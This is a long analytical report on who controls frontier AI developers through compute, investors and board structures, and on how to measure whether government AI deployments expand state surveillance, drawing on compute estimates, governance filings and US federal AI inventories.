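# Who Controls Advanced AI, and Whether It Can Be Deployed Without Expanding State Surveillance

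## What control, deployment and surveillance mean here

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models, and governments now buy them for sensitive work. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Such purchases raise the questions of who controls the system and whether deploying it gives the state more power to watch people. Both are hard to answer without clear definitions of control, deployment and surveillance. An official and a critic can agree on every fact in a contract and still disagree about whether it permits surveillance, because they define the word differently.

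### The models and what they run on

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI", meaning AI that is especially capable and can do many kinds of task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability. It sets no threshold for a model's size or training, and what counts as frontier AI changes as models improve and as users give them new tools and permissions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead defines it as the models that took the most computing to train. This has a practical advantage, since large data centres are hard to hide and regulators could concentrate on five to ten big companies. The capability definition seems more useful for judging surveillance, because a police force cares what a model can do with a large set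 of records, and a model much smaller than the largest may be good enough.

Compute is the specialised computing capacity that developers need to train and run a model: chips, the software that manages them, and the data centres that house them. Much of it belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), so a developer may depend on one of them.

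Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, that largely determine what the model does with any input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on data of their own choosing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) singles out the weights for governance for this reason. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model lets the public download the weights, but usually not the training data, which is why "open source" is often the wrong name for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time,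 but nobody can undo the release.

### Four powers that make up control

In technical AI safety work, "control" usually means the ability to steer or halt a system's behaviour. Here it means the control people and organisations have over a model, and it helps to divide this into four powers.

Control over an AI system includes deciding which data the model is trained on, which behaviour the developer rewards, and what the model learns to refuse. It also includes deciding who gets access. OpenAI used this power when it left intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency out of its Pentagon agreement, so that serving them would take a new contract (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). The developer or seller may also set the terms of use, and someone must be able to withdraw the system when a customer breaks them.

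A cloud provider may be unable to prevent a use that its terms prohibit. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibit such use, and opened a formal review. In September it cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. But the unit appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the first story, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft's terms were already in place, but it seems to have had no way to see what the unit was storing, and the unit seems to have had other providers to turn to.

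### Four routes by which a model reaches a state

How much of this power a developer keeps depends heavily on how the model gets to the agency.

| Route | What to train | Who gets access | On what terms | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public subscription | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, at once |
| Government cloud or classified network | Developer | Developer and agency, by contract | Negotiated | Depends on who runs the servers |
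| Contractor's product | Developer | Mostly the contractor | Contractor, within its licence | Developer, by cutting off the contractor |
| Published weights | Developer until release, then the agency too | Agency | The licence, if it sets any limits | Nobody outside the agency |

With a public subscription, an official signs up as anyone else would, or the agency's programmers connect their software to the developer's service. Every request passes through computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can monitor traffic, change the model and close the account. But Tse and colleagues observe that even providers who run their own service see little of what customers do with the answers. For example, an officer who pastes in forty social media posts and asks for a summary may look much like a market researcher to the developer.

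A government cloud or classified network is the hardest route to assess, because two developers have given nearly opposite accounts of it. OpenAI describes a cloud-only deployment in which it runs its own safety software, keeps security-cleared staff involved and can terminate the contract if the government breaks it. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys its model, it has no visibility, no technical means of control and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Both may be true, since the arrangements differ. Each company also had a reason for its account, as OpenAI was defending a new deal to a worried public and Anthropic was answering the charge that it meddles in military operations. An outsider should ask whose machines the model runs on, who can read the logs and who can push an update.

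On the contractor route, the agency buys a product that contains the model from a company other than the developer. The developer still trains the model, but the contractor deals with the agency. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon could at one time use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology, and that Microsoft's service was not subject to the same policies as OpenAI's own. If the developer objects to one agency's use, it may have to persuade the contractor to stop it or cut off the contractor's other customers as well.

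Developers have the least control over models whose weights they publish. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence. A government can run them on a classified network with no outside connection, and has "no usage policy to negotiate", as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts it. The downloaded models retain the behaviour OpenAI trained into them, but the government can remove it by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, which prevents many would-be abusers from using them. These requirements are unlikely to stop a well-funded state.

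### Two definitions of surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, defines "electronic surveillance" in four ways. Three cover using a surveillance device to acquire the contents of wire or radio communications, with conditions on where the people are and whether the government is targeting them. The fourth covers installing or using a device in the United States to monitor for other kinds of information, where a person reasonably expects privacy and police would need a warrant.

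"Contents" includes who the parties are and the existence of the communication, so the Department of Justice reads the Act as covering more than the words people exchange. The definition of surveillance is still narrow because each of its four meanings requires a device, and it does not mention buying a file of personal data or analysing one that the government already holds.

A functional definition of state surveillance covers any collection or analysis of information about identifiable people, by or for a government, however the information was obtained and whatever the law calls it. The choice of definition can change whether a deployment counts as expanding surveillance. The Pentagon's technology chief has argued that AI contracts need no extra restriction because the law already bars mass surveillance of Americans. But the government does not count buying commercially available information,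 the personal data that brokers sell, as surveillance. Just Security therefore concludes that whether the reassurance holds depends on how surveillance is defined. Contracts can also supply their own definition. Wording that OpenAI and the Pentagon added in March 2026 treats the deliberate tracking of Americans through purchased data as prohibited surveillance.

Officials can know in advance what the legal definition forbids, and courts can enforce it. But it changes when the rules change, a weakness that Fortune (2026) pointed out in OpenAI's agreement, which relies on existing law and military policy. (OpenAI answers that its contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing.) The functional definition is more stable, but it covers almost everything a government does with files. A pension office, for example, analyses information about identifiable people all day. We therefore learn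 very little from finding that a system "involves surveillance" in the functional sense, and should ask whether it expands surveillance.

### Measuring expansion

Surveillance expands when it covers more people, reveals more about each of them, or costs less per person than it did before deployment. A lower cost matters because expense used to protect people from being watched. In a 2012 Supreme Court case about a tracking device on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

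In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the cost of following one suspect for 28 days, assuming federal agents at $50 an hour. Covert pursuit with five cars cost $275 an hour, or $184,800 in total. A GPS tracker on the car cost $0.36 an hour, or $240 in total, because agents only had to install and remove it. Location data from the cheapest phone carrier cost about $0.04 an hour, or $30 in total. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a tenfold fall in cost should trigger constitutional protection. They conceded that the line is somewhat arbitrary, but it separates GPS and phone tracking from the older radio beeper, which agents still had to follow by car and which was only about 2.5 times cheaper than the five-car team.

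Their figures cover acquiring the information and leave out the cost of reviewing it. For a language model that omission is critical, because reading is the part of the work it makes cheaper. A fuller measure would be:

cost per person = (cost of acquiring the data + cost of analysing it) ÷ number of people examined

Two hypothetical cases show how the measures work. Suppose a tax office gives the public an assistant that answers questions and fills in forms. The office already receives a return from every taxpayer, so coverage stays the same. If the assistant discards each conversation, the office learns only what is on the form, and the cost of investigating a taxpayer stays the same. Surveillance therefore does not expand, even though the functional definition covers all of the office's work. Now suppose the office keeps the conversations. People explain themselves when they ask for help,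 and may mention a separation, an illness or a lodger who pays in cash. The second measure, how much the office learns about each taxpayer, then rises even though the model and the interface are unchanged.

In the other case, a police department has bought location records for 400,000 phones. Before deployment, a detective took three hours to study each phone, which cost $150 at $50 an hour, and the department managed 40 a month. It then adds a search tool that uses a language model to draft an account of a phone's movements, which the detective checks in 12 minutes. Ignoring the small cost of computing, analysis now costs $10 per person, a fifteenfold fall. The tool also answers questions such as which phones were at both a particular clinic and a particular protest, by searching the records of all 400,000. The number of people in the database stays the same, but the number whose records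 the department examines rises from 40 a month to everyone in it. The tool may also suggest who is ill or politically active, which nobody had recorded. A lawyer who looked only at how the department acquired the data could still report no change, because it bought no new data, but all three measures show expansion.

The starting point matters as much as the measures. If the department had already owned software that could search every phone at once, much of this expansion would have come from that older product.

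### Why the two questions belong together

A company that alone controls a model can refuse a government. Anthropic did so when it declined to drop contract restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. The refusal had limited force because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic itself offered to help with a smooth handover, and replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, though retraining the staff takes far longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

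The same concentration also helps the government. If five to ten companies matter, a regulator has only a few to deal with, and so does an official who wants a safeguard removed. A state can compel a company by law, threaten its other business, or become so large a customer that the company stops objecting. Whatever the company concedes may affect everyone who uses its model.

Spreading control over advanced AI can make it harder to keep state surveillance from expanding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power. Open weights are one remedy, but they also let any government get a copy of a model, and the developer cannot refuse.

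This report begins with who controls the model, because a developer's promise means little if an investor, a cloud supplier or a minister can overrule it. It then covers how widely governments and companies use the model, tests of what it adds to a state's knowledge of people, and the record of places that have already adopted AI surveillance. Next, it examines the possible limits: what the law already permits, what a contract can forbid, what engineers can build into the system, and how to keep users' conversations out of government files. It ends with whether to spread control more widely, since the case for doing so depends on how well those limits work.

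## Finding out who controls a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer depends on chips, money and a board of directors, and people outside its management may control any of them. To trace control, one therefore has to find out who owns the compute, who pays for it and who elects the directors. At each step, it helps to suppose that a government demands something the developer's executives do not want to provide, such as a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, and to ask who could reject the demand and who could overrule that decision.

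### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the most, with the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total.

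The H100 is a data-centre chip used here as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, so it is probably a rougher guide for police forces and intelligence agencies, which mostly need to run models that someone else has trained.

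Hyperscalers rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from revenue and typical prices, and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total, has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half splits between the big buyers, and Epoch AI adjusts those estimates to fit what the companies spent on buildings and equipment. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easier to assign, because up to the end of 2025 each company kept its own chips and rented them out. Epoch AI then runs a simulation that repeats the calculation with many plausible inputs, which gives a median and a 90% interval.

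The division among buyers is probably the weakest part. Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or January 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Timing adds another error because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, possibly months before anyone switches them on. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gave the same five companies a smaller share, about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both versions show the share rising, so the direction is more reliable than the exact figures.

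Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 amount to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Including them would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13% of a world total of about 20 million. Even so, the companies that own most of the world's AI compute all answer to the US government, which matters a good deal for who could overrule a refusal.

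### Who uses the chips

Most developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had in December 2025 for research, training and running their models, including compute owned by others.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
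| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Looking only at who owns compute would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, because cloud partners own virtually all of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It would also overstate how much compute Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and part of the rest is used to recommend content to users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

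These estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which credited Anthropic with 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even lower figure unless Anthropic paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year. For DeepMind and Meta, nobody outside the companies knows how much compute goes to the laboratory rather than to advertising or other work.

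A developer that rents its chips decides what runs on them during the contract, but the owner decides whether to renew it, at what price, and who gets the next delivery of chips. Control is less clear when Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to other developers' models through their own cloud services, because the developer may have no operational control over the chips that run them. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models may use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. An agency that gets access to a model this way deals with the cloud company first, much as it would with a contractor.

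Ownership has become more complicated since December 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. Both data centres belong to xAI, now part of SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic now rents compute from at least two direct rivals, xAI and Google.

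### What a concentration index shows

Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single owner would score 10,000, and a hundred equal owners would score 100. Squaring gives large owners extra weight.

After Google's 5 million, the same ownership data give Microsoft just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Out of 20 million, the five shares are roughly 25%, 17%, 13%, 11% and 5%, so:

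25² + 17² + 13² + 11² + 5² = 625 + 289 + 169 + 121 + 25 = 1,229

The remaining 29% belongs to many owners whose individual shares are mostly unknown. They add almost nothing to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration if they are all tiny, and about 140 points if each is as big as Oracle, so the index for ownership of AI compute lies between about 1,230 and 1,370. That is well below 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated.

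I would be a mistake to take much comfort from this, because the result depends on which market one chooses.

Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the same chips are counted by designer instead of owner, Nvidia's 65% share alone adds over 4,200 points to the score. The five developers in the table score about 2,200 if they are treated as the whole market, but they contribute only about 325 points if their shares are measured against all the AI compute in operation, which was roughly 16 million H100-equivalents.

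The calculation also assumes that owners are independent of one another. The index doesn't reflect that Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it through DeepMind. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) makes the general point that several models may be on sale while all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Meta's 11% is also misleading because Meta has no cloud business, so a developer looking to rent chips has fewer options than the index implies.

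### Investors, suppliers and lenders

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to trace because it had to disclose them when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a simultaneous private sale. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares and Broadcom about $1 billion. Broadcom helps Google design its TPU chips and sells them. It now owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with computing equipment, and has offered to lend it money towards the cost of that equipment.

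Google's pledges to Anthropic are easy to confuse with its payments. Before the listing, Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion if Anthropic asked for it and met certain conditions. Google's $10 billion share purchase reduced that pledge to $10 billion. Adding the purchase to the original pledge gives $30 billion, but Anthropic could get at most $20 billion from the two together, and only half of that was certain.

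Anthropic has promised to spend far larger sums. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure in Anthropic's October filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because leases are only one kind of commitment. He also calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The commitments are more than five times what Anthropic has ever raised, so they are better evidence of whom it will depend on in later years than of what it has already spent. Orders can also run ahead of deliveries. Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPUs by early 2026, but Epoch AI assumes that few or none arrived in 2025.

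It is less clear how much Anthropic needs its investors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes Anthropic as a company that will spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz calls it profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Both could turn out to be right, since the large commitments fall due later. But Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before the listing, so it could probably go against an investor's wishes for some time.

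OpenAI has a similar mixture of suppliers and owners. It rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. It also signed deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the business, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month earlier, Nvidia had announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. That announcement was a statement of intent rather than $100 billion of funding.

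xAI is different because it owns most of the chips it uses, although outside investors own part of Colossus 2. Since the merger, its money has come through SpaceX, which also collects rent from Anthropic and Google. Anyone tracing control of xAI will therefore quickly reach whoever controls SpaceX.

A supplier that is also a shareholder can have a lot of influence over a developer without holding a majority, or even any votes. Suppose a developer wants to refuse a government's demand, but its main supplier sells to the same government and would prefer it to agree. Even if the supplier's shares carry no votes, it can offer its newest chips to other customers first or decline to renew a lease. If it has promised the developer a loan, it may be able to withhold the money by insisting on the loan's conditions. It may not need to threaten any of this, because the developer's executives can foresee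 it. The supplier has more influence when chips are scarce. Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, so a developer that lost a supplier would struggle to replace it cheaply.

Suppliers also depend on developers, however. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips, and may have been using more than half of the Trainium2 chips in operation at the end of 2025. Amazon would lose heavily by driving it away. Anthropic has also added suppliers, which reduces each one's leverage. Suppliers probably influence prices, timing and which customers a developer is willing to upset, without having a veto.

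### Who elects the board

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual split of voting power. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. Strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and employees other than the founders get shares that carry votes only on limited matters.

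*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the partners without votes. It also reports that if a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The founders' special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the trust's power has no end date.

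Suppose Anthropic's chief executive refuses a government's demand, and investors object because the refusal costs sales. The investors cannot vote the chief executive out. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects, as well as shareholders' returns. This would give them a legal reason to support the refusal despite the lost sales. The directors, most of whom the trust chooses, could also overrule the refusal.

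If the executives agreed to the demand instead, the trustees would have a harder job. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust, which picks four of the seven directors, can stop company decisions. It would presumably have to work through those directors and replace them if they would not act. That could take weeks, while an agency might start using the model within days.

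It has been hard to establish who can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted that a provision let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers, and argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In late 2025, an override required either 85% of the voting stock or specified majorities of the founders' shares and of two groups of investors' shares. By October 2026, loops (2026) could find no override in the company's amended certificate of incorporation, and inferred in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that any override must be in Anthropic's unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, others inside the company could not easily overturn a refusal or a concession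 that the founders and staff both support.

A vacant board seat can affect control of a company as much as a share class can. Just before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie. Although the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, it would have lost a vote in which the two groups disagreed and the chief executive sided with the shareholders' directors.

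OpenAI is the best-known case in which formal votes did not decide the outcome. On 17 November 2023 its board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts how employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later while most of the directors who had removed him left. The investors did not need votes to have this effect, because OpenAI depended on its staff and its investors' money, and the board had no plan for doing without either. This is only one case, and the directors had explained their decision badly, so a board with a clearer public reason might have held out for longer.

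Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. This power gives the foundation control, although it held only about 26% of the shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation could in principle stop the company from giving in to a government, or overrule its refusal to do so. But the two boards had almost the same members at the start, so mostly the same people would have been making both the company's decision and the foundation's.

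Control is simpler at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, where founders hold most of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta by the same method, and Elon Musk has long held a majority at SpaceX. Multiple share classes are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had them. A controlling founder can refuse a government's demands without fear of the shareholders, but if the founder gives in, nobody else in the company can reverse the decision. The founder may also have interests outside AI that officials can use in bargaining. SpaceX, for instance, launches satellites for the US government.

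Shareholdings are a weaker guide to who controls Chinese developers. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A stake that small would barely change a concentration index. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, whether or not the state owns any shares. Officials do not run a private Chinese developer's daily business, and the developer can still bargain or delay, but it has little legal ground for refusing. Epoch AI cautions that its figure for Chinese compute does not imply government ownership, but ownership may be the wrong measure of state control in such cases.

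| Developer | Who elects most of the directors | Who inside could overrule executives who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust | The board |
| OpenAI | The foundation | The board, or the foundation by replacing it |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, if they agree | Alphabet's management or board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody, if Zuckerberg is the one refusing |
| SpaceXAI | Musk | Nobody, if Musk is the one refusing |
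| Chinese developers | Founders and investors, sometimes with a director whom the state appoints | The board, though the state can insist by law |

### Whether competition already limits developers

One reply is that no developer has much power, because each has several strong rivals. There is good evidence for this, since OpenAI used only about a tenth of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and its lead over DeepMind is within the margin of error. Customers also leave when they are unhappy. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a strong new model from OpenAI, users' dislike of several Claude models, and problems over how long one of those models retained data. Suppliers face competition too, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies to prevent a few hyperscalers from dominating its market.

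This rivalry may not last in its present form, because OpenAI and Anthropic have recently been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. This is not a forecast, since chip production or funding could easily hold them back, but it shows how quickly a field of five could narrow to two.

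A more basic difficulty is that competition gives power to customers, and the government is one of them. If one developer refuses a demand, its rivals have a reason to accept it, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Competition therefore does little to make a refusal last. It also makes it harder for a developer to impose its own views on a government, which some people will reasonably see as an advantage, since voters did not elect the developer.

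Marciniak offers a more useful test than counting a developer's competitors. He considers private power most dangerous to people's rights when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective way to challenge them. An agency choosing between five developers can replace its provider quite easily, but a person whose phone records the agency feeds into the model can't, and may never learn which company supplied the model.

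## Measuring how far governments and companies use AI

Government agencies seldom tell people that their records have been fed into a model, so estimates of how widely governments use AI have to rely on indirect evidence. Some governments publish inventories in which each agency lists its own uses. Procurement records list contracts and their value. Surveys record whether firms or workers say they use AI, and developers can count users and messages in their own logs. These sources count different things, so an agency that gives one chatbot to 50,000 staff might appear as one line in an inventory, one contract, one "yes" in a survey and several million messages in a log.

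### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, combines the lists. OMB published the newest inventory, which has 3,611 entries for 2025, on 14 April 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 710 entries for 2023 and puts the rise from 2024 to 2025 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%. Both use the same total for 2025, but Government Executive starts from 1,757 entries for 2024, whereas Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130, probably because Brookings used a later version of the 2024 list that included late submissions.

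Each entry is a "use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. Agencies must include plans, pilots and uses they dropped during the past year, so the total overstates how many use cases are running. About half the entries, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment.

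The total also leaves a lot out. OMB lets agencies report 20 everyday uses collectively, such as drafting documents, summarising long reports and searching an agency's own information, because so much office software now includes AI. But searching and summarising also made the police department's phone-tracking tool in the earlier hypothetical so cheap to use. An agency must still list such a use separately if it judges the use to be high-impact, so what the total omits depends heavily on agencies' own judgement.

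The Department of Health and Human Services has the most entries, around 450. NASA has 425 and the Department of Veterans Affairs 367, according to CDO Magazine. These three and the Departments of Energy and Justice account for just over half of the inventory. Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out Brookings' analysis, told FedScoop that the overall increase was "probably both" better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA." Agencies also disagree about what to list. Some listed R and Stata, which are ordinary programming languages for statistics, and a few listed them more than once.

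### Who decides that a use is high-impact

Agencies rated 445 entries, or 12.3%, as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. In 2024 they gave a similar label to 351 entries, or 16.5%, under a broader test that included AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. The narrower test matters for surveillance because software that picks out people for an officer to investigate influences what happens to them, but the agency can nearly always say the officer made the decision.

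Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years. Most of those with the 2024 label kept it, but agencies removed it from 32, including nine that the Department of Justice uses for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Two offices in the Department of Justice seem to have rated the same tool differently. Only one considered PATTERN, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, to be high-impact.

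Once an agency fully deploys a use labeled high-impact, it must report whether it has tested the system, monitors it for harm and lets people appeal. Some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses.

### What the inventory leaves out

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit anything to the inventory, and other agencies can leave out national security systems and most basic research. An agency may also withhold an entry from the public version if the law protects the information, but not just to avoid embarrassment. The Department of Justice withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Such secrecy has ordinary reasons, since a full list of an intelligence agency's tools would help the people it is trying to find. However, it leaves the inventory with the least information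 about the agencies that do the most surveillance.

Public inventories can also omit AI systems that they should list. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that 15 of them correct or complete their inventories. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they had. They reported 433, of which only 5% were in the government's public register. I would trust a count that auditors collect more than one that agencies volunteer, although the Dutch audit covers only one year.

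### What contracts add

Procurement records do cover the Pentagon. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) searched federal contracts by keyword and found 1,743 for AI. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed to pay, $7.2 billion under these contracts, less than 8% of their potential value of $91.8 billion. Potential value is the total if agencies take up every option and place every order that the contracts allow, and they may never spend the amount not yet obligated.

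In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza compare these sums with their figures for 2024. Obligations grew almost elevenfold, from $675 million, and potential value grew twentyfold, from $4.6 billion. These are not yearly growth rates, because the batches of contracts they compared cover periods of unequal length.

The Pentagon accounted for 1,319 of the contracts and 98.9% of the potential value. The agencies that must file inventories account for only about 1%, so the contract data and the inventories cover almost entirely different parts of the government. Someone who read only the inventory would conclude that the federal government uses AI mostly for health care and space science.

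A keyword search of contracts can miss an ordinary software contract under which the supplier later adds a language model, and it can include a large contract in which AI plays a small part. Contract prices are also a poor measure of how much agencies use AI. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, so an agency could give it to its entire staff and barely affect the spending figures.

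### Counting the users of GenAI.mil

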